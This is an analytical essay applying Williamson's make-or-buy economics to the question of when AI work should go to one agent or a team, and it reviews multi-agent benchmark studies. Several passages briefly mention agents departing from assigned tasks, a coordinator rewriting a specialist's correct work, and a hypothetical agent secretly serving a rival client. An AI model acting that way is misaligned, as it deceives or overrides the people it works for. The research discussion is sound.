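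The calculation leaves out several things. A coordinator has to combine the results, so suppose this takes ten steps, with a 5,000-token report from each agent in its context throughout. AI companies often charge less for text that a model has just processed (caching), so suppose rereading costs a tenth as much as a first reading. The agents may also repeat one another's work, so suppose each needs ten extra steps to find information another agent already has. The table shows how each change affects the limit on its own.

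| What changes | Four agents are cheaper if the briefing is shorter than |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37,500 tokens |
| A coordinator combines four reports | about 35,000 |
| Rereading costs a tenth as much | about 27,600 |
| Each agent spends ten extra steps on repeated work | about 18,100 |

The coordinator has little effect on the limit, but repeated work halves it. Caching has a larger effect than the table shows, because it also reduces the total saving. If no briefing were needed, four agents would save the equivalent of 375,000 full-price tokens with caching, compared with 3.75 million without caching.

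The most important omission is the quality of the work. At GPT-6.1 Terra's input price of $1 per million tokens, using four agents instead of one saves at most $3.75. If a wrong design costs the pump firm $100, that saving disappears once dividing the work raises the error rate by 3.75 percentage points, which could easily happen if the briefing leaves out the old accident. Dividing the work could also reduce errors, since a single agent may overlook something in a record of 100,000 tokens. Four agents can also finish sooner by working at the same time if their parts don't depend on one another. Only tests that give the same job to one agent and to several can settle which effect is larger.

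### Evidence from cars and chips

Economists have studied whether communication affects what firms make themselves. Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, extended transaction-cost theory to include know-how and the cost of transferring it. They tested the theory on American car companies with a statistical model of the choice to make or buy, and concluded that the development of human skills has an important effect on where a firm's boundaries should lie.

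According to Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), researchers found that General Motors and Ford were more likely to design and make a component themselves when a supplier that developed it would gain an advantage it could exploit. They took this as evidence of hold-up. A supplier that has worked out how to make a part knows things its rivals don't, so the car company would find it expensive to switch.

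But the cost of switching in this account is largely a cost of communication. Suppose it would cost the pump firm 30 to teach a second foundry what the first has learned. A foundry that exploits its position can then raise its price by almost 30 before the pump firm leaves. An honest foundry won't, so the pump firm doesn't need to buy it to avoid being exploited. However, if designers and casters also solve problems faster within one company, the pump firm might cast the valve itself even if every foundry is honest. Both explanations predict that car companies will make the parts that take the most know-how, so the study can't distinguish between them.

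Monteverde (1995), in *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, came closer to measuring communication itself. He wanted to explain the rise of "fabless" companies, which design chips and leave other companies to make them. He hypothesized that designing and making a chip within one company is more efficient when the design engineers need a lot of unstructured conversation with the manufacturing engineers. A company has less reason to own a factory if it can put everything its manufacturer needs into a file.

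Unstructured conversation is a better measure of communication than know-how is, but it doesn't exclude hold-up either. Baldwin explains why conversation and hold-up tend to occur together. When two designs depend on each other, each is worth less with any other partner, so people have made specific investments in the same places where they have to talk most. Engineers who spend a year discussing one factory's process learn things that are of little use at another.

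To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases where their predictions differ. One is a part that takes constant discussion but that several suppliers could already make equally well. Another is a part that needs an expensive special mould but almost no discussion. If firms make the first kind themselves and buy the second, communication matters more than hold-up, and if they do the reverse, hold-up matters more.

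Later work on these industries has a similar difficulty. *Complementarity Among Vertical Integration Decisions* (Novak and Stern, 2007) examines whether making one part of a car in-house increases the benefit of making others in-house. One reason it gives is that good coordination may depend on effort that no contract can specify. An honest supplier would make the effort anyway, so this reason depends at least partly on self-interest. Constance Helfat's explanation of chipmaking depends less on self-interest. Tuck School of Business' *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry* describes her view that chips improve at a predictable pace, and that companies such as Intel design and make them in-house to keep the two closely aligned.

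Two other studies that Baldwin discusses count against the idea that companies need a common owner to exchange a lot of information. Mayer and Argyres followed a computer company and a software company through eleven rounds of contracts. The companies gradually learned to define, measure and reward the design information they exchanged, and they trusted each other more even as the contracts got longer. Hoetker studied notebook computers and found that companies changed suppliers more often when a product divided cleanly into parts, but were no more likely to buy those parts from outside.

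## Williamson's predictions with opportunism removed

In the car and chip industries, hold-up and the need to communicate usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. In a model, we can remove hold-up and leave everything else in place. Williamson's 1985 book graphs when a firm should make a part and when it should buy one, and the graph is easy to redraw without opportunism.

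### Two cost lines

The graph plots the cost of running an exchange against asset specificity, *k*. Williamson at first leaves out production costs and assumes that the firm needs a fixed quantity. He also assumes that the market is cheaper at *k* = 0, because independent suppliers keep whatever they save and firms are bureaucratic. As *k* rises, he assumes, the cost of using the market rises faster than the cost of working inside the firm, because two parties who can't easily leave each other have to bargain over every change.

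Williamson gives no figures, but suppose that buying costs 2 + 3*k* and making costs 6 + *k*. Both cost 8 at *k* = 2, so the pump firm should buy any valve with a lower *k* and make any valve with a higher one.

| Asset specificity (*k*) | Buy | Make | Buy, without hold-up | Make, without the extra bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
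| 3 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Williamson then adds production costs. An outside foundry can pool orders from many customers, so it casts valves more cheaply than the pump firm could. This advantage shrinks as the valve becomes more specialized, because fewer other customers order it. If the foundry can still cast the valve for 2 less at *k* = 3, the pump firm should start making its own valves at *k* = 3 instead of *k* = 2. Williamson concludes that a firm never integrates to save production costs alone, and that large firms make more of their own parts because they can keep a whole plant busy.

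Each unit of *k* adds 3 to the cost of buying. Suppose that 1 of this is the effort of working out changes to an unusual part, which the pump firm would also have to spend if it made the valve itself, and that hold-up adds the other 2 through haggling, refusals and safeguards. Without hold-up, buying costs 2 + *k*, which is 4 less than making at every level of specificity, so the pump firm should buy even the most unusual valve.

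This comparison is lopsided because it removes opportunism from the market but leaves it inside the firm. Making costs 6 at *k* = 0, and part of that may come from managers and owners taking advantage of each other. If opportunism accounts for all of the extra 4, making also costs 2 + *k* and the lines coincide. Who owns the foundry then makes no difference, as Williamson concluded in the 1999 passage that Hodgson quotes.

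The foundry's production advantage disappears too. Williamson points out in a footnote that the pump firm could build a foundry big enough to cast as cheaply as anyone and sell the surplus valves to its rivals. He expects the rivals to refuse because they would fear being at its mercy, but honest firms would have no such fear.

When the cost lines for making and buying coincide, a tiny difference decides which the firm should do. If designers and casters explain changes to each other slightly more cheaply when they work for one owner, making might cost 2 + 0.9*k*, and the pump firm should make every valve with a *k* above zero. If an independent foundry understands changes slightly better because it has seen many customers' valves, the pump firm should buy every valve. Williamson therefore needs the costs of honest communication to be exactly the same under both arrangements, which is a much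 stronger claim than that they are small. Hodgson needs only a small difference in favour of the firm, although his argument doesn't establish one.

### Why one firm doesn't own everything

Whether the cost of making falls by 4 depends on why firms are bureaucratic. Williamson approached this by asking why a policy he calls selective intervention doesn't work. Under this policy, two firms merge and the new owner leaves both alone except when stepping in would bring a gain. If the policy worked, the merged firm would do as well as the two separate firms when left alone, and better when the owner stepped in. By the same reasoning, it should keep merging until one firm owned everything.

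In 1967 Williamson had argued that communication limited the size of firms, because reports and orders lose accuracy as they pass through the layers of a large firm. He compared this to an experiment by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, in which 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and ended up with a recognisable cat. By 1985 Williamson had rejected this explanation, because an owner who steps in only occasionally doesn't need reports about everything.

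Williamson's new answer was that neither side can rely on the other's promises. The owner can shift profits to itself, for instance by lowering the price one division charges another, and the foundry's manager can neglect the machines. Because the manager has sold the machines, he can't use them for something else if he dislikes the price, as an independent foundry could. To avoid these abuses, the firm pays him a salary, which gives him less reason to save money.

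Williamson gives some examples, which he calls merely suggestive. Around 1900, some New England factory owners provided space, machines and materials to contractors, who hired their own workers and earned a negotiated price per piece. The contractors neglected the machines and delayed improvements until they had settled the next contract, while the owners pushed for better terms when they thought the contractors were earning too much. In late 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals, promising to give its staff special pay and to run it as an independent company. But a Tenneco vice-president said the company had to "ensure internal equity", and by October 1981 Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff.

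If both sides in the New England factories had kept a general clause, the contractors would have looked after the machines and the owners would not have cut the contractors' earnings. Selective intervention would also have worked, which would have removed the limit on the size of the firm. Tenneco is a less clear case, because the other employees could object to unequal pay without anyone being deceived. An AI service without interests wouldn't object, so this problem wouldn't arise among such services.

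Williamson thinks that managers overestimate their ability to handle complicated problems, so they interfere too much even when they mean well. This cost of bureaucracy doesn't depend on self-interest. Selective intervention requires an owner who is both honest and able to tell when stepping in will help. A firm that expects to interfere too much should refuse any merger with only a small expected gain. Williamson compares this remedy to Odysseus telling his crew to tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

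If well-meant interference accounts for 1 of the extra 4, making costs 3 + *k* and buying stays cheaper by 1. An honest pump firm can also press a bad idea on an independent foundry, but the foundry can refuse, whereas a division has to obey. The market therefore has some advantage, though a smaller one if the owner's ideas are usually good. A coordinating AI agent could make the same mistake as an overconfident manager by rewriting a specialist's correct work.

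### Specificity, uncertainty and frequency

Williamson's main prediction is that firms make an input themselves when buying it would leave them dependent on a supplier. This prediction fails among services without opportunism, because no supplier exploits the dependence.

Asset specificity was already a weak reason for ownership for some investments. Williamson noted that a buyer can own a special mould and lend it to whichever supplier makes the best bid, so the mould alone is a poor reason to buy the foundry. Skills are harder to move. He also noted that long-standing partners develop a specialised language and pick up on nuances, which makes communication easier. Even if every foundry is honest, the pump firm has to teach a new one when it switches. Specificity is therefore still a reason to keep the same partner, though not a reason to own it. The pump firm should likewise keep a drawing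 service that has learned its habits, whether that service is a separate agent or part of a larger one.

In Williamson's theory, uncertainty matters only when the investment is specific to the exchange. Each surprise then gives the parties an occasion to bargain, so frequent surprises favor moving the exchange inside the firm. He adds that they can also favor the market, if the buyer gives up the special design for a standard part.

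Without opportunism the bargaining disappears, but people and services still have to find out what has changed. The economist Tjalling Koopmans thought that much uncertainty arises because one decision-maker can't find out what others are deciding at the same time, and he judged this at least as important as unpredictable changes in nature or in consumers' tastes. Williamson called this kind of uncertainty "rather innocent" and was more interested in people who hide or distort their plans. Removing opportunism ends the distortion but not the uncertainty Koopmans described.

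The prediction therefore still holds because of communication cost, but it now depends on which surprises occur. In his overview for students, Williamson distinguishes changes that each party can make alone, in response to prices, from changes that need deliberate coordination. If bronze gets more expensive, the alloy service can find a cheaper supplier without telling anyone. If the customer doubles the pressure, the neck and the alloy have to change together. Suppose each joint change costs 0.5 in messages. One change in a hundred orders hardly matters, but twenty during a single design cost 10, which one agent handling both the neck and the alloy would save. This would be true even if the firm could replace the services overnight, whereas Williamson's version applies only to specific investments.

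Frequency matters to Williamson because special arrangements are expensive to set up. A firm that needs an unusual part every week can justify its own foundry, but a firm that needs one every ten years is better off with a contract and an outside arbitrator, who spreads his costs over many clients. This reasoning fails without hazards, because there is then nothing for the foundry or the arbitrator to protect against.

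Honest services also have set-up costs, but these favour several agents when work is frequent and one agent when it is rare. Suppose it costs 60 to write standing instructions that let separate drawing and calculating services work together, and dividing the work then saves 2 per valve. The instructions recover their cost after 30 valves. In Williamson's theory, by contrast, frequent exchanges favour a single owner. Support for his prediction among people is mixed, and Anderson and Schmittlein's study of sales forces counts against it.

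### Measurement, incentives and safeguards

Williamson writes that costly measurement is no problem if neither party tries to exploit what only it knows. An honest owner of a used car will tell the buyer about its faults. A firm could ask an honest travelling salesman whether he had been lazy or unlucky, so it would no longer need to make him an employee in order to watch him. Williamson also cites Roy Kenney and Benjamin Klein's study of uncut diamonds, which vary in quality even after sellers sort them into more than two thousand categories. Buyers could waste a lot of effort picking out the best stones, so the seller offers them in ready-made groups under special rules. Buyers who had promised to maximise joint profit wouldn't waste this effort, so the rules would be unnecessary.

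But it isn't true of a drawing that contains an error nobody has noticed, because the service can't disclose what it doesn't know. The prediction that firms bring hard-to-measure work in-house is therefore wrong about ownership, since an honest inspector doesn't need to own the business. It is still a guide to where to divide the work, because verification still has a cost.

Williamson also predicts that firms give weaker incentives than markets do. He uses this to explain why car companies sold through independent dealers. Customers wanted to trade in their old cars, which someone had to value. A salaried salesman had less reason than a dealer to bargain carefully, because he wouldn't keep all the gain from a good bargain or bear all the loss from a bad one. An AI service that takes no share of the gain would value the car just as carefully for the car company as for the dealer.

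Reimbursing a supplier's costs would also become practical between firms. Williamson thinks it works better inside a firm, because an independent supplier can claim for equipment and then use it to serve other customers, and because internal auditors get more help from colleagues, who may hint at where the "dead bodies lie". With honest accounts, reimbursement would work equally well within and between firms, so the predicted difference in incentives fails. A developer still has to choose how strongly to reward a service for a measurable score during training, but the danger of rewarding the wrong thing is the same whoever owns the service.

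Williamson's remaining prediction concerns safeguards such as hostages. A hostage, in his sense, is something valuable that one side loses if it breaks off the exchange. In his model the supplier invests before the buyer knows how much it will want the goods. Suppose the foundry spends 12 on a mould, and casting the valve will cost another 20. The valve's value to the pump firm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the pump firm may cancel once it learns the value. Once the mould is made, the valve is worth casting if its value is above 20.

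If the pump firm pays only for valves it takes, the foundry has to charge 40 to break even. It then sells 60 per cent of the time and receives 24 on average, which covers 12 for casting and 12 for the mould. But the pump firm cancels whenever the value is between 20 and 40, even though casting the valve would have been worthwhile. This happens one time in five and wastes an average of 10 each time, so the two firms together lose an average of 2 per order.

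Now suppose the pump firm pledges 12, which the foundry keeps if the pump firm cancels. The price can fall to 32, and the pump firm takes any valve worth more than 20, because cancelling costs it 12. The foundry receives 80% × 32 + 20% × 12 = 28 on average. Its costs average 80% × 20 + 12 = 28, so it breaks even, and the two firms no longer lose the 2.

An honest pump firm could get the same result without a pledge by promising to take every valve worth more than 20 at a price of 35. The foundry would again receive 28 on average. But the pump firm would sometimes have to pay 35 for a valve worth 25, even though it could save 10 by claiming that the valve was worth less than 20. Hostages are therefore unnecessary only if the parties keep promises that cost them money.

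Other safeguards are still useful to honest parties. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company with something close to a general clause. If an unforeseen event made the contract unfair, both companies had to share information and act in good faith to put it right. They also agreed that an adjusted price more than 10 per cent away from the market price would count as a hardship, and that an arbitrator would take over if they couldn't settle a claim within 60 days. Specification cost might lead two honest companies to keep both the definition and the arbitrator, because they can disagree about what is fair.

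| Williamson's prediction | Without opportunism | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Firms make parts that need specific investments | Fails | A reason to keep the same partner, through communication cost |
| Surprises push exchanges with specific investments into the firm | Survives through communication cost | Surprises that force tasks to change together favour one agent |
| Frequent exchanges justify special arrangements | Survives through specification cost, in a different form | Frequent work justifies standing instructions, which favour several agents |
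| Firms bring hard-to-measure work in-house | Fails for ownership, survives for dividing work through verification cost | Divide the work where results are easy to check |
| Incentives are weaker in firms than in markets | Fails | Nothing that depends on ownership |
| Hostages protect specific investments | Fails | Definitions and arbitration survive through specification cost |
| Broken promises limit the size of firms | Indeterminate | Well-meant interference may still favour smaller firms |

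### A prediction about bundling

With opportunism removed, the theory gives little guidance about who should own AI services, though the companies that sell them can still exploit their customers. It gives more guidance about bundling. Two tasks should go to one agent when a lot has to pass between them and what passes is hard to check, and to separate agents when little has to pass and it is easy to check. The client's dependence on the supplier of either service should not affect this choice. This is an inference from the costs that remain when services are honest, and Williamson didn't make it.

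Dividing two tasks between services brings a gain, such as lower running costs or a more specialised service. It also has a handover cost, which consists of the instructions, the messages and the loss from errors that the receiving service can't catch. The designer should divide the tasks if the gain is larger than the handover cost.

Suppose the drawing and calculating services have to share 40 decisions at a cost of 0.1 each, and errors in the drawing that the calculating service can't spot add another 3 on average. The handover then costs 7, so if dividing the tasks gains 5, one agent should do both. The drawing service also passes orders to a service that schedules the furnaces, but that handover requires only a quantity and a deadline, and anyone can check the finished schedule. If it costs 0.3 and dividing the tasks gains 1, scheduling should have its own agent.

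Now suppose that any of a dozen models could do the drawing and the calculation, but only one company sells the scheduling model, and the pump firm has spent heavily on adapting to it. Applying Williamson's rule about specific investments to agents instead of firms would mean bundling the scheduling and separating the other two. But the handover costs haven't changed, so the prediction here is that the drawing and the calculation will be bundled and the scheduling kept separate. The pump firm could protect itself from the seller without bundling by owning the scheduling model's weights.

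The prediction is less definite when agents need to exchange little information but the result is hard to check, as with the summary of old valve-failure reports. If an omission would have serious consequences, the agent that designs the valve should probably read the reports itself. Otherwise, a separate summarising service is fine. The prediction applies to agents that do the work, not to separate reviewers, which are most useful where the work is hard to judge.

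Researchers could test this prediction by giving pairs of tasks to one agent and to two, using the same model and budget, and varying how much information from the first task the second required. All the services would have one owner, so that no company could exploit another. If two agents did no worse relative to one agent as the amount of information increased, the prediction would be wrong about communication. Researchers could test the part about checking in the same way, by varying how easily the second agent could detect a fault in what it received.

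Testing the claim about dependence would require a different comparison, in which researchers vary only the cost of replacing one of the services and keep the handover and the difficulty of checking the same. If a single agent's advantage grew as replacement became more expensive, dependence would matter after all, perhaps because the services were exploiting it. These experiments would have to measure cost and quality instead of counting designers' choices, since a designer may use one general agent simply because it is the easiest to buy.

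## Tests of one agent against several

If the bundling prediction is right, closely linked tasks should go to one agent and easily separated tasks to several. Researchers could test this once a single language model was general enough to do a whole job alone or share it with copies of itself. No such model existed when Drexler published his report in 2019, so people argued from the history of firms and software.

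### What people expected in 2019

The economist Robin Hanson applied the make-or-buy question to Drexler's services in a 2019 blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He wrote that "smaller tends to be more efficient" except where work needs close coordination or is hard to put in a contract. Hanson thought people who expected one huge AI were making a mistake similar to that of Marx and Engels, who had expected one monopolist to dominate each industry. He expected large AI systems to need a lot of internal structure, as large software does.

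Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, expected services to arrive first but thought a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one. He thought so because end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole job instead of building and connecting separate parts, had already worked better in image recognition and language processing.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives two more reasons. One is that many jobs don't split well. While writing the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would work with another that wrote essays. The other is that people use the same abilities for most of what they do, so it may be cheaper to build one system with those abilities than to build them into many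 services.

Ngo's first reason is communication overhead. Another reviewer, Peter McCluskey, thought that if people had to check each piece of a divided job, a cure for cancer might arrive hours or months later.

Hanson's analogy is weaker for services without self-interest, because Williamson argues that firms are limited in size by the failure of certain promises, and honest services would keep those promises. Hanson's evidence is also about ownership, while Shah and Ngo asked how many agents should do the work.

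Developers have since adopted foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. Suppose training a separate model for each of ten tasks costs 100 per task, or 1,000 in total. A general model that costs 500 to train and 10 to adapt to each task costs 600 for all ten, and an eleventh task adds only 10. This supports Ngo's argument about shared abilities.

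Some specialisation still saves money, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. If shrinking the general model into a translator costs 5 and saves 0.01 per translation, it recovers its cost after 500 translations. A model that advises a chief executive needs much more of its general knowledge, so shrinking it may cost more than it saves.

But foundation models don't settle whether one agent should do a whole job, because several copies of one model can still divide it.

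### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of agent teams built with seven popular software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure by analysing 150 records with human experts, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records. They sort the failures into three categories, which roughly match the costs of specifying, communicating and checking.

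| Category | Share of failures (%) | Example | Nearest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 | An agent departs from the task it was given | Specification |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3 | An agent ignores what another one told it | Communication |
| Task verification | 23.5 | Nobody checks the result properly | Verification |

"Misalignment" here means that the agents fail to work together, whatever their goals. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws nearly the same parallel, linking the categories to each agent's instructions, the handovers between agents and the criteria for a finished job.

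The match is looser for system design. That category includes repeating steps and losing track of the conversation, which can also happen to an agent working alone, and disobeying clear instructions, which a better specification wouldn't necessarily prevent. The 44.2 per cent is therefore too high an estimate of the share of failures caused by poor specification.

These are also shares of the failures that occurred in teams, so they can't show whether one agent would have failed less often. Cemri and colleagues did find that teams succeeded more often after a redesign, even with the same model, so some of the failures were due to how developers had set up the teams. Cemri and colleagues also conjecture that better models alone won't remove the problems.

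Two cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), both involving teams of agents estimating probabilities, show how such failures happen without any bad motive. In one, a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised one another's answers. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

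### Which jobs gain from division

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The tests covered four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator divided the job, checked what the others sent back and combined it. In the third, the agents discussed the job as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion among the agents. The table gives average success rates for one agent and the first two kinds of team. Some of the rates are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

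| Tasks | One agent (%) | Team with a coordinator (%) | Separate agents, answers joined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

Dividing the work lowered performance by 0.3 per cent on average across every kind of team and task, but the individual results included very large gains and losses.

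The financial tasks divided naturally among several agents. One read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, one agent can make a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in a grid and crafting the wall. When a team did it, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting.

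These results fit the prediction that dividing a task among agents helps when its parts are separable and hurts when they are linked. But the Minecraft example is an easy case, since few designers would divide a three-step job among three agents. It shows that needless division is wasteful, and is weaker evidence about long jobs whose parts depend on one another.

Kim and colleagues also had no measure of separability that distinguished the two cases in advance. They gave each set of tasks a complexity score from 0 to 1, based on difficulty and on how far each step depends on earlier ones. Financial analysis, which had the largest gain, scored 0.41, and Minecraft, which had the largest loss, scored 0.42. The researchers' explanation for the difference is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, by examining records of the agents at work.

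Office work scored 0, meaning that its steps hardly depended on one another, yet the best kind of team did only 5.6 per cent better than one agent. This is compatible with the prediction, because easy handovers are a reason to divide a job only if dividing it brings a gain.

### Errors and checking

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of failed tasks. If a single agent failed half its tasks, a team given the same tasks could fail at most twice as many. Teams actually failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

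Checking seemed to help. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7 per cent in teams that had a coordinator or discussed their answers. The reduction was largest, at 31.4 per cent, in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers and so easier to check. In teams that combined their answers without checking them, errors rose by 4.6 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that a designer should divide a job when its results are easy to check.

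A coordinator also reduced omissions. Single agents left out something they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for teams with a coordinator. Adding direct discussion between agents to the coordinator raised the rate of misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. The centralised networks in Bolton and Dewatripont's model avoid this kind of problem by having few direct links between members.

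Larger teams also spent more time coordinating. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, that a team of *n* agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Doubling the team from three to six nearly triples the turns, so each agent takes more turns as the team grows, much as coordination cost per worker rises in Becker and Murphy's model. But the curve is fitted to averages, and teams of the same size differed widely. Three agents that worked separately took 11 turns, while three that discussed the job took 26.

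### Is there a ceiling?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination remains. If so, improvements in models would strengthen the case for a single agent on any fixed set of tasks.

The evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. One term in their statistical model represents the idea that extra agents help less where a single agent already does well. That term was no longer significant at the usual level after they corrected for testing 19 terms at once. The term that passed both of their main checks shows only that teams tend to do better on tasks where single agents do better.

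The threshold correctly predicted the result in about 15 of 16 cases on software repair and command-line tasks. But the tests used only 20 tasks from each set, so each success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. OpenAI's models were a clear exception on the financial tasks, where they succeeded on 46.5 per cent working alone, slightly above the threshold, and on 79 per cent with a coordinator.

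### Giving both sides the same budget

Teams usually use more tokens than a single agent, so a team may do better only because its client has paid for more work. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore argues for comparing a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, counting each message twice because one agent writes it and another reads it.

Kim and colleagues tried to match budgets, but their figures suggest that they didn't fully succeed. Teams with a coordinator had almost the same average success rate as single agents (46.3 against 46.6 per cent), but only 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, against 67.7 for single agents, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

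Budgets also matter for two engineering accounts published in June 2025. Anthropic described a research system made up of several agents, while Cognition, which sells a coding agent, called its post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Neither account is an independent test, since each company was writing about its own products. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that such systems use 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed much of its agents' advantage to this extra computing. Both companies may be right about their own work, since research often splits into separate questions, while the parts of a program have to fit together.

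Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well on an equal budget. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* a message that an agent writes from *C*. A theorem called the data processing inequality gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. An agent that has *C* could write the message to itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher.

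The theorem assumes that a single agent can make full use of everything in its context. Suppose the job record includes a warning about an old valve failure. If a team passes the warning on 95 per cent of the time and a single agent notices it 98 per cent of the time, the single agent does better. If the record grows until the single agent notices the warning only 90 per cent of the time, the team does better. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that teams will catch up when a long or confusing context makes one agent less reliable. The theorem also doesn't cover a job whose material is too long for one agent to read.

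They tested the idea on questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the wife of a film's director was born. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models. The single agent and each team had the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

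| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens (%) | 500 thinking tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Agents work through the steps in order | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| Agents solve separate parts at the same time | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Agents play different roles | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Agents debate | 37.0 | 38.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because neither one agent nor several could do useful reasoning with so few. At every larger budget, they found that a single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 500 tokens, it led a debate by only one percentage point, so it is safer to say that a single agent did as well as several than that it did better.

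Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one set of questions, where it scored 66 per cent as a debating or step-by-step team and 60 per cent alone. The budgets may not have been equal in practice, because a single call to Gemini tended to show much less reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team that made several calls showed more.

The small differences fit the prediction about bundling, because often only a name has to pass from one step to the next. But the next agent may struggle to spot a wrong name, which would favour a single agent. Tran and Kiela didn't vary how much had to pass between agents or how easily the receiver could check it, so their results can't separate these effects.

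They also counted only thinking tokens, leaving out those used to read instructions and messages, which can be a large number. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for how a team's shared budget shrinks. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens and each agent's instructions and repeated messages take up 500. A single agent that answers in one go has 9,500 tokens left for reasoning. Four agents that talk for three rounds have 8,000 left to spread over twelve turns, or about 667 per turn. Dividing a job can also reduce reading, as in the earlier example of a 100-step job, but only if the agents don't need to reread one another's work.

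Two other studies measured token use directly. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total, which the client pays for, kept rising as the team grew. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divided each system's score by the tokens it used. One agent had the highest score per token on two sets of question-answering tasks, while teams had the highest on writing stories and reducing stereotypes.

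Stories and stereotypes aren't obviously more separable than questions. Teams may do well on them because several agents produce more varied suggestions. This can count as a gain from division under the bundling prediction, but the prediction can't be used to estimate the size of the gain in advance.

### Copies, specialists and newer models

Most of these teams were copies of one general model with different instructions. Drexler expected developers to build separate services for different tasks, and experiments with copies can't show how much that would help, so they could understate the gain from specialising. They could also understate the difficulty of the handover, because copies may understand one another better than services from different companies would.

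Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed different models on the web task. Mixed teams run by a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed the job scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. But these teams combined strong and weak general models rather than specialists, so the results provide little evidence about Drexler's services.

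Teams that belong to one owner also avoid some problems that arise between companies. The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different clients and keep private records, and adds failures to the earlier list. In one, an agent never discovers what another agent can do, which resembles Coase's cost of finding someone to trade with.

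The models are another limitation. The newest ones in Kim and colleagues' main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues also tested their predictions on models they had held back, but only on the web task. They cite an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve.

Newer models could change the result in either direction. If a model overlooks less in a long record, splitting the work among several agents helps less. But less goes wrong at each handover when models write better instructions and catch more of other agents' mistakes. People also give better models harder jobs, so a single agent may not stay above any particular success rate for long.

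None of these experiments isolates the effect of self-interest. The researchers gave the agents in a team a common task but didn't check whether any agent had other aims, and some of the failures they recorded could have involved concealment. They could test for self-interest by running the same team on the same job twice, once with a shared goal and once with one agent secretly serving a rival client, and also giving the job to a single agent. The difference between the two team results would show the effect of the rival interest. If the team with a shared goal still did worse than the single agent, problems with specification, verification and communication would be the likelier causes.
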